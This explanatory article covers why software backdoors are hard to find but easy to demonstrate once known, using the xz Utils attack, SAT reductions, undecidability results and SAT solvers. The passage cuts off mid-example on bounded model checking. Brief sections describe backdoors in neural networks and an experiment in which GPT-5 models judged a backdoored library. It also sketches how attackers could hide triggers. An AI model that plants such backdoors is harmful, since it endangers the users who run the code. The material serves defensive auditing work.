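# Why Backdoors in Code Are Hard to Find and Easy to Demonstrate: Computational Complexity and AI Code Auditing

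## Backdoors, and the gap between finding one and showing one

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in a program, that violates what the program should do, and that they can set off with an input or sequence of inputs called the trigger. Auditors look for backdoors and ordinary faults by reading code and running it on test inputs. People have done this for decades with conventional tools, and AI models now do some of it.

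Finding a backdoor's trigger can require searching through more inputs than any computer could try, while checking a trigger that someone else supplies takes one run of the program. Computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, makes this difference precise.

### Triggers, specifications and bugs

*ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example using sudo, a Unix tool that lets a user run a command with another user's rights after typing a password. A hypothetical attacker adds two lines to the function that checks the password, so that it reports success if the typed text is "let_me_in", whatever the real check found. Anyone who knows this phrase, called the trigger, has full control of every machine that runs this copy of sudo.

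Those two lines are wrong only relative to a specification, a statement of what a program may and may not do. For sudo, the relevant rule is that a command runs only for an entitled user who has typed the correct password. People usually keep such rules in their heads, where automated tools can't use them. Most testing tools look for crashes, and a well-written backdoor doesn't crash the program when triggered. Kokkonis and colleagues therefore had to give their tool a substitute for the specification, the rule that two inputs of the same kind, such as two wrong passwords, should lead the program to make similar requests to the operating system. A normal wrong password makes sudo print an error, whereas "let_me_in" makes it start a new process, and the tool reports the mismatch.

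The word "backdoor" has been used loosely. Thomas and Francillon (2018), in *Backdoors*, complained that neither researchers nor the press had a rigorous definition. Thomas (2018), in *Backdoor detection systems for embedded devices*, defined a backdoor as something intentionally included in a system, with a means of triggering it, that subverts the system's expected security. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, proposed a test with criteria for intent, consent and access, all of which must be met. Consent matters because manufacturers sometimes build in password recovery and tell the owners about it.

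Both Thomas and Zdziarski rely on intent, which separates a backdoor from an accidental bug but is the one element an auditor can't determine from the code. In November 2003, someone slipped a two-line change into a copy of the Linux kernel's source. The lines appeared to check whether the caller had administrator rights. But they used one equals sign where a comparison in C needs two, a mistake a programmer could make by accident, so they granted those rights instead of checking for them.

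Mathematically, a program is flawed if any input makes it break its specification, whether the programmer intended the flaw or not. Intent still matters in practice because it affects which inputs cause the failure. Ordinary use may expose an accidental bug, but a saboteur can choose a trigger that no tester would ever type.

### The xz Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools whose library, liblzma, is on most Linux machines. On Debian, Fedora and some other distributions, the OpenSSH remote login server, sshd, loads this library indirectly. According to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name "Jia Tan" spent over two years as a helpful contributor to the project and became a maintainer. On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan hid machine code in the project's repository, inside files that looked like test data, and released version 5.6.0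 the next day.

Ordinary review missed the code because of where it was hidden. The test files were binary, and according to the project's long-standing notes, many such files had been made by hand, so there was no better source to read. The script that extracted the code from them and built it into the library was in the release archive but not the repository, among other build files that legitimately appear only in the archive. Richard Jones of Red Hat (2024) wrote on a Fedora mailing list that his team was very unlikely to have found the problem even after days of inspecting the archive.

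Jones's team did see a symptom of the backdoor when, from 4 March, the memory-checking tool valgrind reported errors in the new library. The engineers notified Jia Tan and, for Fedora 40, switched off the feature the errors pointed to. This also disabled the backdoor, though nobody knew that. On 9 March, Jia Tan shipped a repaired backdoor in version 5.6.1, disguised as a bug fix. The engineers were competent and had evidence of the backdoor, but they treated it as an accidental bug because such errors nearly always come from one.

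Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in xz because it slowed down logins. His public disclosure, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), reports that a failed login on his test machine took 0.8 seconds with the new library and 0.3 seconds without it. He had also seen valgrind errors. The delay came from the backdoor's inefficient search of the server's memory for the function it was designed to replace. Freund told NPR, in *One engineer may have saved the world from a massive cyber attack* (2024), that he was "trying to do something else" at the time, and the interviewer quoted his remark online that "we got unreasonably lucky". A better-written backdoor would not have caused this delay, and it's hard to say how long it would have gone undetected.

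Freund's warning went public on 29 March, 34 days after the release of 5.6.0. Confirmation took about two days. *Understanding Red Hat's response to the XZ security incident* (Red Hat, 2024) dates his first message to Debian's security team to 27 March (Cox has the 28th). By the 28th, Debian had gone back to an older version and Red Hat had written rules for detecting the malicious code. Another engineer, Florian Weimer, isolated the injected code for others to study. Red Hat also found no record of the malicious file in VirusTotal, a large database of scanned files.

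Checking the rest of the project took much longer. Tukaani, the project behind xz, published the first full version of its review notes, along with clean releases, on 29 May, two months after the disclosure. Some of the delay came from practical problems, such as GitHub's temporary shutdown of the repositories. But the maintainer also had to satisfy himself about everything else that Jia Tan had touched, while Freund's readers only had to confirm one piece of bad code.

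### Why outsiders could not set it off

Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, shared a preliminary account of the trigger, which Patrakov (2024) reposted to the mailing list that Freund had used. It works roughly like this:

1. A client that wants to log in can send sshd a certificate, which includes a public key of the client's choosing. The server calls a standard function to check the certificate's signature, and the backdoor has replaced that function.
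2. The replacement reads a message out of the number that makes up the client's key, checks it against a simple pattern, and decrypts it with a key that is fixed in the code.
3. It then checks a digital signature in the message, made with a scheme called Ed448. The signature must cover the identity of the particular server.
4. If the signature is valid, the server runs the command in the message. If any check fails, the server goes on as normal.

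A digital signature scheme has a private key for signing and a public key for checking signatures. The backdoor's code contained the public key, where anyone could read it, and the attacker kept the private key. An outsider could therefore understand the whole mechanism and still be unable to write a message that the backdoor would accept. Valsorda concluded that, unless the backdoor had a bug, nobody could build a reliable scanner to test servers over the network, because an infected server responds to outsiders just as a clean one does.

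Valsorda described the trigger as impossible to replay, but another researcher, Juliano Rizzo, claimed that a captured message could be reused against the server for which the attacker had signed it. Rizzo's claim appears in posts that the grugq collected in a security newsletter. If he is right, an eavesdropper could also have used the backdoor on a server, but only after the holder of the private key had used it there.

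### Three audit tasks

"Finding a backdoor" can mean at least three things. An auditor might produce an input that triggers it, locate the code responsible without having a trigger, or only tell a backdoored program from a clean one, without having a trigger or a location.

A trigger is the most useful thing to have, because anyone who also has a specification can run the program and see the violation. The trigger usually leads to the backdoor's code as well, since an investigator can record which instructions run with the trigger and which run without it. Freund used a version of this method without a trigger. He had noticed that the backdoor stayed dormant if he set a certain environment variable (a setting that a program reads when it starts), so he could compare a run where the backdoor was active with one where it wasn't and find where they diverged.

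Triggering a backdoor can be impossible in practice even after someone has found it. By the end of March 2024, many people could point to the malicious code in xz, but none of them had the private key needed to trigger it. To demonstrate the backdoor, Anthony Weems had to put his own key into a test copy, as he describes in a post in the grugq's newsletter. He changed only the key, so his copy was good evidence of what the original would do for its author. But his demonstration didn't provide a trigger for the original, and it depended on someone having already located the code.

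A model can also succeed at the second task and fail at the third. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment on the compiled xz library. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini, each summarised the changes between the clean version 5.4.7 and the backdoored 5.6.0, and picked out the five most suspicious functions. Each model then judged whether the new version was malicious, once from its own summaries and once from the other's. GPT-5 was right both times. GPT-5 mini was right when it used GPT-5's summaries but called the library benign when it used its own, even though GPT-5 had reached the correct answer from those same summaries.

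Neither model had to produce a trigger. Both also had advantages that an auditor often lacks. They could compare the code with a clean earlier version, and either may have recognised the backdoor, which had been in the news for over a year when OpenAI released GPT-5.

All three tasks are easy for the "let_me_in" backdoor, because reading the source code is enough to complete them. For xz, finding the trigger was infeasible, while the other two tasks were difficult but feasible. Cryptographers have also designed backdoors that make even the third task infeasible under standard assumptions.

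### How large a blind search is

Suppose a trigger is one particular eight-byte (64-bit) value. There are 2^64 such values, or about 18 billion billion. An auditor who tries a billion per second would need about 585 years to try them all, and half that on average to find the right one. A million machines working at that rate could try them all in about five hours, so an eight-byte trigger isn't safe from a rich and determined auditor. With a sixteen-byte trigger, the same machines would need around 10^16 years.

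An auditor can often do much better than blind search. If the program compares the input with a secret value one byte at a time, a testing tool can detect when it has the first byte right, then move on to the second. An eight-byte secret then takes at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses. Kokkonis and colleagues explain that modern testing tools rewrite programs to create this kind of feedback. As far as anyone knows, a signature check like the one in xz gives no such feedback, because a nearly correct signature fails in the same way as a random one.

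Whether a trigger is hard to find therefore depends on whether some method beats blind search, and complexity theory has a vocabulary for this.

### P, NP and witnesses

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. For n = 64, n³ is about 262,000, while 2^n is about 18 billion billion, as in the last example. Theorists use "polynomial time" as a rough stand-in for "feasible", although an algorithm that takes n^100 steps also counts as polynomial and would be too slow to use.

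P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have a witness, a short piece of evidence that anyone can check in polynomial time.

The standard example of a problem in NP is SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false makes a given logical formula true. For example, the formula "(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)" is true when x and z are true and y is false. This assignment is a witness, and checking it takes one read through the formula. Three variables have only eight possible assignments, but 64 variables have 2^64, and nobody knows a method that avoids exponential work on every formula.

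"Does this program have a trigger?" fits the same mould, provided that there are polynomial limits on the length of the inputs and on the program's running time, and that a violation of the specification is easy to recognise. The trigger is the witness, and checking it means running the program. (Without such limits, no algorithm can answer the question for every program.)

Checking the opposite claim, that a program has no trigger, is a problem in coNP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "no" answers have witnesses. A single trigger refutes the claim, but nobody knows of a kind of short evidence that would confirm it for every program that has no trigger. Passing a billion tests shows that those billion inputs are harmless, but any untested input could still be a trigger.

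A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. SAT is NP-hard, and so is deciding whether a program has a trigger, because SAT can be translated into that problem. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method works for every program. Individual programs can still be easy to audit, such as sudo with "let_me_in".

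Nearly all complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked answers have no efficient way of finding those answers. As of October 2026 nobody had settled the question, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has since 2000 offered a million-dollar prize. If P equals NP, some polynomial-time algorithm would find a trigger whenever one exists, though it might still be too slow to use. It could even compute a working xz trigger from the public key in the code, because forging a signature is also a search for something that a fast check accepts. A proof that P ≠ NP would give the attacker only limited help, because it would establish only that some instances are hard, while a backdoor like the one in xz needs forgery to be hard for the particular key its author picked.

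## Why deciding whether a program contains a backdoor is NP-hard

A few lines of code can turn a SAT problem into an auditing problem, a kind of translation called a reduction. Given any logical formula, we can write a program that has a trigger exactly when the formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. An auditor that could always decide in polynomial time whether a program has a trigger could then also solve SAT in polynomial time, by auditing that program.

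### From a formula to a login program

Take a login program that reads a password and n option flags, each of which is 0 or 1. Its specification is that it grants access only if the password is correct, whatever the flags are. Given a formula φ with n variables, build a program P_φ that works like this:

1. Read the password and the flags x1, …, xn.
2. Evaluate φ on the flags, counting 1 as true and 0 as false.
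3. If φ is true, grant access.
4. Otherwise, check the password as usual.

If some assignment satisfies φ, anyone can set the flags to that assignment and log in with a wrong password, which violates the specification. If no assignment satisfies φ, the program never grants access at step 3 and behaves exactly like a login program without a backdoor. So P_φ has a trigger if and only if φ is satisfiable. The translation from φ to P_φ runs in polynomial time, as the reduction requires, because it only pastes φ into a fixed template.

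Here is an example with three flags, where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

(x1 ∨ x2) ∧ (¬x1 ∨ x2) ∧ (¬x2 ∨ x3) ∧ (¬x1 ∨ ¬x3)

The formula is true only if all four bracketed parts, called clauses, are true. There are eight ways to set the flags:

| x1 | x2 | x3 | First clause that fails | What the program does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (x1 ∨ x2) | Checks the password |
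| 0 | 0 | 1 | (x1 ∨ x2) | Checks the password |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | (¬x2 ∨ x3) | Checks the password |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | None | Grants access |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | (¬x1 ∨ x2) | Checks the password |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (¬x1 ∨ x2) | Checks the password |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (¬x2 ∨ x3) | Checks the password |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (¬x1 ∨ ¬x3) | Checks the password |

The only trigger is x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x3 = 1. An auditor could also find it by reasoning. Whatever x1 is, the first two clauses together force x2 to be 1. The third clause then forces x3 to be 1, and the fourth forces x1 to be 0.

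Adding a fifth clause, (x1 ∨ ¬x2), leaves the program with no trigger. The old trigger fails this clause because it sets x1 to 0 and x2 to 1, and the other seven settings still fail the original clauses. The new program still contains a line that grants access without a password, but no input makes the program reach it. The safe program's source code differs from the backdoored program's by a single condition.

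Both programs are easy to audit because they are small and because every clause has only two parts. An algorithm can solve any formula of this kind in polynomial time by following what each choice forces, much as above. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for clauses with three parts. That version of the problem, 3-SAT, is as hard as SAT in general.

The auditor can read the formula in the source code, but determining whether any input satisfies it is hard. Of the three audit tasks, locating the suspicious code is trivial here. A human reviewer would object to it immediately, because a login program shouldn't grant access based on its option flags. To benefit from the hardness, an attacker would have to make the condition look like something the program legitimately computes. The attacker would also need a formula that they know how to satisfy but that is hard for everyone else, and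 NP-hardness alone doesn't guarantee that anyone can produce such formulas.

### What one input can settle

A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP, which makes it one of the hardest problems in NP. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete. (Research on SAT uses the word "backdoor" in an unrelated sense. As Gaspers and Szeider (2011) explain in *Backdoors to Satisfaction*, it means a small set of variables that makes a formula easy to solve for anyone who knows the set.)

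The reduction shows that deciding whether a program has a trigger is NP-hard. If input length and running time are polynomially bounded, the problem is also in NP, and therefore NP-complete.

Bueno, Compton and colleagues (2013) proved a similar theorem about packed malware in *Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively*. Packed malware carries its real code in compressed or encrypted form and unpacks it before running it. They asked whether any input makes a given program unpack code within a time limit t. For the hardness half of the proof, they wrote a 3-SAT formula into a program's data and made the program unpack code only if its input satisfied the formula. P_φ is built the same way, except that it grants access instead of unpacking code.

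The theorem depends on writing the time limit in unary, as a string of t ones. In decimal, a limit of a trillion steps would add only 13 digits to the problem statement. The run would then be exponentially long compared with the statement, so checking a trigger by running the program would no longer count as polynomial.

Deciding the opposite, that a program is safe, is coNP-complete under the same limits, which makes it one of the hardest problems in coNP. The input 0, 1, 1 is enough to show that the four-clause program is unsafe, but no single input can show that the five-clause program is safe. Running all eight inputs does show it, though this is practical only because the program has so few flags.

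Proving that a program is safe can take far fewer steps than testing every input. In the five-clause program, the first four clauses force x1 to be 0 and x2 to be 1, and the fifth forbids that combination, so the program is safe. No one knows whether every safe program has such a short proof.

### Recognising a known virus

Viruses can be hard to recognise even after someone has analysed them. If a virus always has the same text, an antivirus scanner can look for it in time proportional to the length of the file. But many viruses rewrite themselves as they spread, and Spinellis (2003), in *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses is NP-Complete*, used a reduction from SAT to show that recognising such viruses without error is NP-complete, even when their length is bounded.

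His virus has three parts: a copying routine f that contains a formula of N variables, a true-or-false marker s, and a counter c. Each time the virus copies itself, the routine evaluates the formula, using the binary digits of the counter as the values of its variables. If the formula is true, the routine sets the marker to true in the new copy, and it stays true in all later copies. The routine then adds one to the counter, stopping when the counter reaches 2^N.

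After 2^N copies, the virus has tried every assignment, so a virus that starts as (f, false, 0) has a descendant (f, true, 2^N) exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Spinellis gives the example (x0 ∨ x1) ∧ ¬x0, whose only solution is x0 = 0, x1 = 1. The marker turns true in the third copy, and the fourth copy is (f, true, 4). A scanner that could always tell in polynomial time whether one file is a mutation of another would therefore solve SAT.

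Although the title includes "NP-complete", the argument establishes only NP-hardness. NP-completeness would also require every mutation to have a short witness of its descent. A satisfying assignment would be enough for this particular virus, but for mutating viruses in general the obvious witness is the list of intermediate copies, which can be exponentially long.

Spinellis also describes how to avoid the problem by accepting some false alarms. A scanner that flags every file of the form (f, s, c), whatever the marker and counter are, runs in linear time. It wrongly flags some combinations that the virus could never produce, but ordinary software almost never has this form, so users would tolerate the false alarms.

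The same approach works on P_φ. An auditor could reject every login program in which option flags can lead to a line that grants access. This rule needs no search, and it wrongly rejects only programs like the five-clause one, which nobody has a reason to write. Such rules do more harm when legitimate software contains the pattern they forbid. A ban on binary test files that reviewers can't read would have kept the backdoor out of xz, but it would also have ruled out the legitimate versions that came before.

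### Programs that keep state

Servers run for months and keep state between requests, so a backdoor's trigger can be a long sequence of requests. Suppose a server counts failed logins with a 64-bit counter, and an attacker has made it grant access when the counter reaches its maximum. This takes a few lines of code, but the shortest trigger is a sequence of about 2^64 failed logins, which is too long a witness for anyone to check.

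Theorists study this situation with Boolean programs, which have a fixed list of instructions and a fixed number of true-or-false variables. The auditor must decide whether the program can ever reach a particular bad state. This problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A program with m instructions and k variables has at most m × 2^k configurations, and an algorithm can search them while keeping only a few in memory at once.

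The question is also PSPACE-hard. *Branching-Time Model Checking Gap-Order Constraint Systems* (2013) shows this by a reduction from quantified Boolean formulas, which are statements such as "for every x there is a y that makes this formula true". A small program can use loops to step through the values of x and y, and enter the bad state only if the whole statement holds. The loops raise the difficulty, since the question is in NP for programs without them, as Monniaux (2022) notes in *The complexity gap in the static analysis of cache accesses*.

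PSPACE contains both NP and coNP. Most theorists believe it is larger than either, although nobody has proved that it is even larger than P. If a problem is in PSPACE, so is its opposite, because an algorithm can reverse its answer. For programs with loops and bounded memory, confirming that a program has a trigger is therefore formally as hard as confirming that it is safe.

Even knowing the trigger may not help the auditor of such a program. *Tight Polynomial Bounds for Loop Programs in Polynomial Space* (2020) uses the fact that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a Boolean program with no input ever stops. Every variable starts as false and the program has only one possible run, so there is no trigger to search for. The problem is hard because the run can be exponentially long.

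These cases have limited relevance to real backdoors, because a backdoor that takes 2^64 requests to trigger is unusable. A practical backdoor has a short trigger and responds quickly, so it falls within the limits under which the problem is NP-complete. The PSPACE result matters more to someone trying to prove that a program is safe, who has to rule out long sequences as well as short ones.

Procedure calls make the problem even harder. Monniaux gives an example in which each procedure calls the next one twice and the last one executes a single instruction. With n levels of calls, the program needs only a few lines per level but executes that instruction 2^n times. For Boolean programs with procedure calls, including recursive ones, reachability is EXPTIME-complete. Monniaux credits this result to Godefroid and Yannakakis and gives a new proof. EXPTIME is the class of problems that an algorithm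 can solve in exponential time, and theorists have proved that it is larger than P. So no polynomial-time method can always decide reachability correctly for these programs, even if P = NP.

### Programs without limits

When programs have no limit on memory or time, no auditor can be right about every program, however long the auditor works. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, shows that no algorithm can decide any property of what programs do, unless the property is true of all programs or of none. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, so an auditor can easily check whether the source code contains "let_me_in", but no general method can decide whether typing it grants access.

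The usual proof starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program eventually stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) uses this result to show that perfect virus detection is impossible, and the same argument applies to backdoors. For any program Q, we can write a login program that first runs Q and then lets everyone in. The login program has a trigger exactly when Q stops, so a perfect auditor would solve the halting problem.

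This argument fails if Q itself does the forbidden thing and then runs forever. Evans prevents this by first altering Q so that anything it writes goes to shadow copies of the files, which are thrown away afterwards. The altered Q stops in the same cases as the original but can't cause a violation of its own.

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, had already given a more direct argument. Suppose a procedure D always correctly determines whether a program is a virus. Cohen's "contradictory virus" runs D on itself and infects other programs exactly when D classifies it as not a virus, so D is wrong either way. A program could defeat a supposedly perfect backdoor auditor in the same way, by running the auditor on itself and accepting a master password only if the verdict is "safe".

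The contradiction arises only if the program has time to finish running D. If the program must stop within t steps and D needs more than t, the program has to stop before D returns a verdict. A slow auditor can therefore correctly classify every program that obeys the time limit by running it on each permitted input. With a time limit, the problem is solvable, but solving it takes a great deal of computation.

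According to Bueno and colleagues, *An Abstract Theory of Computer Viruses* (Adleman, 1988) showed that some questions about viruses are even harder, because they are Π2-complete. Such problems have the form "for every x there is a y such that…", with no limit on x or y, and no algorithm could solve them even if it could look up whether any given program halts. Bueno and colleagues also credit Thimbleby and others with a proof that no algorithm can detect all Trojan horses, which are programs that misuse their user's rights to do something the user didn't intend. This makes Trojan horses more similar to backdoors than viruses are.

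Even here, some of the asymmetry between finding triggers and proving safety remains. An auditor can run the program on every input in rotation, giving each a few more steps in every round. This search will eventually find a trigger if there is one whose violation shows up after finitely many steps. If the program has no trigger, the search never ends, and no other method can confirm the safety of every safe program.

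Cohen pointed out that a suitable scheme could detect any particular virus. His example virus put the line 1234567 at the top of each infected file, so a scanner could look for that line. An attacker could respond by changing it to 123456. Chess and White later described mutating viruses that no detector can catch without error, even one written by someone who fully understands the virus. Errors here include false alarms, so a scanner that tolerates false alarms could still catch all of these viruses.

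Many security papers have cited undecidability as though it settled the question of automated analysis. Bueno and colleagues collected examples, including a 2005 magazine article that denied there would ever be a general test "to decide whether a piece of software contains malicious code". They objected that the theorems assume unlimited memory and time, which no real computer has. The objection is correct, but finite memory alone doesn't make the problem practical to solve. They estimate that searching all the configurations of a real computer would take many orders of magnitude longer than the lifetime of the universe. Results that assume a time limit are more informative for auditors. With that limit, the problem is NP-complete, and the worst case may be rare.

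### Neural networks

Some programs contain a neural network, whose behaviour depends on numerical weights that mean little to a human reader. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero if it isn't. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether some permitted input makes such a network produce a specified kind of output, even if the network has only one layer.

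The reduction closely resembles the one for login programs. A short online proof, *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard*, builds a one-layer network from a 3-SAT formula, and the example with four clauses works too after a small adjustment. Write σ for the ReLU function. A network's inputs can be any real numbers, so the first step is to add up this expression for each input x:

σ(x) + σ(−x) − 2σ(x − 1) − 2σ(−x − 1)

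The function equals 1 when x is 1 or −1 and is less than 1 everywhere else. With three inputs, its values add up to 3 only if each input is 1 (true) or −1 (false).

The second step is to subtract a penalty for each clause. For (x1 ∨ x2), the penalty is σ(−x1 − x2 − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are −1 and 0 for the other three combinations of 1 and −1. The finished network's output reaches 3 exactly when the inputs satisfy every clause. For the four-clause formula, this happens only at x1 = −1, x2 = 1, x3 = 1. With the fifth clause, (x1 ∨ ¬x2), the output at that point drops to 2, and no input produces 3. If an output of 3 or more means "grant access", the four-clause network has a trigger and the five-clause network doesn't.

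*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version of the 2021 work, also proves that the problem is in NP. A witness made of real numbers might need too many digits to write down, so the proof has to show that whenever a witness exists, a short enough one does too. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson calls the question of whether some input makes a network output 1 "just provably NP-hard". For a related problem about random networks, he treats a bad input as the witness, so the claim that a network is safe is in coNP, as it is for ordinary programs.

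Tools that verify neural networks have to work around this hardness. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) credits the paper that introduced the Reluplex tool with proving one version of the problem NP-complete. It explains that a tool that always reaches a definite answer can therefore take exponential time in the worst case, while one that uses a polynomial-time approximation must sometimes fail to reach one.

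The worst-case question, whether any input causes bad output, is also a poor test for sabotage. *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard* points out that modern networks fail on many inputs that nobody planted. The answer is therefore probably yes for most real networks, and finding one such input isn't evidence that somebody tampered with the network.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can be harder to analyse. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) considers a simplified type whose attention mechanism picks out a single position in the text at each step. Deciding whether two such transformers always behave alike is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can take exponential memory as well as time. The paper also reports a proof by Sälzer and colleagues that verification is undecidable for softmax transformers, which are closer to real ones, if their numerical precision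 has no fixed limit. A deployed model has fixed precision and a maximum input length, so anyone can check whether a prompt is harmful by running the model once. Deciding whether such a model has a harmful prompt is therefore in NP.

### Specifications and trusted copies

All of these results assume a specification. The specification for P_φ was a single sentence about passwords, and the problem was still NP-hard. Without a specification, the question of whether a program has a backdoor has no definite answer. Evans gives the example of a program that replaces advertisements in web pages. It could be malware, an ad blocker the owner installed, or a nuisance the user knowingly accepted in exchange for something else, and the code could be the same in all three cases.

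Cohen had this problem with his own definition of a virus, a program that modifies other programs to include a possibly evolved copy of itself. A compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run, meets this definition when someone uses it to compile a new version of itself. Cohen called it a "legitimate virus". Whether its behaviour is acceptable depends on what its users want, which no analysis of the code can determine.

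If nobody has written a specification, an auditor might instead ask whether the program ever behaves differently from a trusted version. Checking that two files are identical is easy, and Spinellis lists comparison with known-good copies, usually by checksum, as one of the two common ways to detect viruses. But comparing files is useful only if the program wasn't supposed to change. Once somebody has legitimately rewritten part of the code, the auditor has to compare behaviour instead of text.

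Deciding whether two Boolean circuits compute the same output for every setting of their fixed number of input bits is coNP-complete. Jordan (2013), in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*, gives the short standard proof. If two circuits aren't equivalent, any input on which their outputs differ is a witness that anyone can check. The hardness follows from Cook's theorem. In the login example, P_φ behaves exactly like the ordinary login program if and only if φ is unsatisfiable, so an efficient way to compare the two would also solve SAT efficiently. Having a trusted copy to compare against therefore removes the need to write a specification without making the search easier.

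Equivalence is undecidable for unbounded programs. Cohen proved this with two variants of a virus that are identical except in how they use a supposed equivalence checker. Each variant runs the checker on the pair. The checker's answer is always wrong, because one variant prints 1 and the other prints 0 if it returns "equivalent", and neither prints anything if it returns "different".

A trusted copy also has practical limits. People publish new versions to change what the program does, so the comparison will turn up intended differences, and someone has to decide which are acceptable. That again requires a specification, at least for the parts that changed. And if the trusted copy already contains the backdoor, both versions respond to the trigger in the same way, so comparing them won't reveal it.

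Cohen suggested that defenders could exploit the difficulty of comparing programs. Ken Thompson had described a C compiler that detects when it is compiling the Unix login program and inserts a backdoor for its author. It also detects and infects new versions of the compiler. Cohen proposed writing a new login program and a new compiler that worked like the old ones but looked very different. If even the "best AI program of the day" couldn't establish that the old and new versions were equivalent in the time a compilation takes, the infected compiler presumably couldn't either, and it would compile the new programs without infecting them. He added that someone who knew exactly how the detection worked could probably get around this defence easily.

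Hardware designers routinely compare circuits with reference versions, even though the problem is hard in the worst case. Jordan notes that many design packages include equivalence checkers. *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis* (2026) describes the task as solved for engineering purposes for circuits without memory, thanks to methods based on SAT solvers and computer algebra.

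## What solvers and automated testing find despite NP-hardness

Engineers can routinely check whether two circuits are equivalent, even though the problem is coNP-complete, because the circuits they compare are rarely worst cases. Most code likewise leads to formulas very different from the hardest ones, and an attacker who adds a hard formula still has to disguise it. Auditors can therefore find many backdoors with general-purpose tools, such as SAT solvers and tools that run the program on many inputs.

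### Worst-case and average-case hardness

A problem is hard on average if every efficient algorithm fails on a substantial share of inputs drawn at random by some specified method. The method affects how hard the inputs are. Random formulas are usually satisfiable when they have few clauses per variable and usually unsatisfiable when they have many. Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, describe experiments in which solvers took longest when the number of clauses per variable was near the point where this changes.

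According to Bogdanov and Trevisan's *Average-Case Complexity* (2008), it is a major open question whether a proof that P ≠ NP would show that some problem in NP is hard on average. As far as anyone has proved, hard formulas might exist with no efficient way to produce them. Cryptographers assume that someone can efficiently produce hard formulas with known solutions, as an attacker would need to. *Algorithmic Applications of Hypergraph and Partition Containers* (2022) notes that most cryptographic tools based on complexity theory depend on NP containing problems that are hard on average.

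Random formulas are a poor model of ordinary code, though. Standard solvers need exponential time on random formulas, but *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) describes how engineers used solvers to help check parts of Intel's Core i7 processor. *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (2021) reports that solvers can handle real-world formulas with tens of millions of variables and clauses.

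The same solvers can fail on much smaller formulas designed to be difficult. *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017) gives the example of the pigeonhole principle. For n holes, the formula encodes the claim that n + 1 pigeons can each have a hole to themselves. A person can see that this is impossible, but the usual kind of solver needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n.

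### How a SAT solver works

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. The solver guesses the value of a variable and works out what the guess forces. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a new clause that stops it from making the same mistake again. Take this formula with five variables:

(¬x1 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ x4) ∧ (¬x1 ∨ ¬x4 ∨ x5) ∧ (¬x3 ∨ ¬x4 ∨ ¬x5) ∧ (¬x2 ∨ x3 ∨ x4)

A solver might proceed like this:

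1. Guess x1 = 1. Every clause can still become true in at least two ways, so the guess forces nothing.
2. Guess x2 = 1. This forces nothing either.
3. Guess x3 = 1. The first clause now forces x4 to be 1, and the second forces x5 to be 1. But then every part of the third clause is false.
4. Trace the contradiction back to its causes. The values of x4 and x5 followed from x1 and x3, and x2 played no part. So x1 and x3 can't both be 1, and the solver adds the clause (¬x1 ∨ ¬x3).
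5. Go back to the point where only x1 had a value. The new clause forces x3 to be 0.
6. Guess x2 = 1 again. The fourth clause forces x4 to be 1, and the second forces x5 to be 1. Every clause is now true.

The new clause rules out 8 of the 32 possible assignments after a single mistake. In a formula with thousands of variables, a short learned clause rules out far more assignments than the solver could check one by one. If the solver reaches a contradiction that doesn't depend on any guess, the formula is unsatisfiable.

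Nobody fully understands why this works so well on real formulas. One proposed explanation is that their variables form clusters with few connections between them, which researchers call community structure. But *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (Mull, Fremont and Seshia, 2016) proved that SAT is still NP-hard for formulas with this structure. Singh and colleagues suggest that a solver can refute some formulas one chunk at a time, carrying forward only a short summary of what it has learned. They prove that an idealised CDCL solver is fast on such formulas, and that these include certain formulas about floating-point addition. This explains only part of the solvers' success. An auditor therefore has no guarantee that a solver will finish on a particular program. Solvers have a long record of success, but mostly on formulas that nobody had designed to be hard.

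### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking turns a program and its specification into a single formula, which is satisfiable exactly when the program can violate the specification within a set number of steps. Suppose a server stores a one-byte number s, which starts at 0. Each request includes a digit r, and the server replaces s with 3s + r. An attacker has added a line that grants access without a password if s reaches 77.

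To check the first two requests, the tool gives each new value of s its own name and combines these conditions:

- s1 = r1
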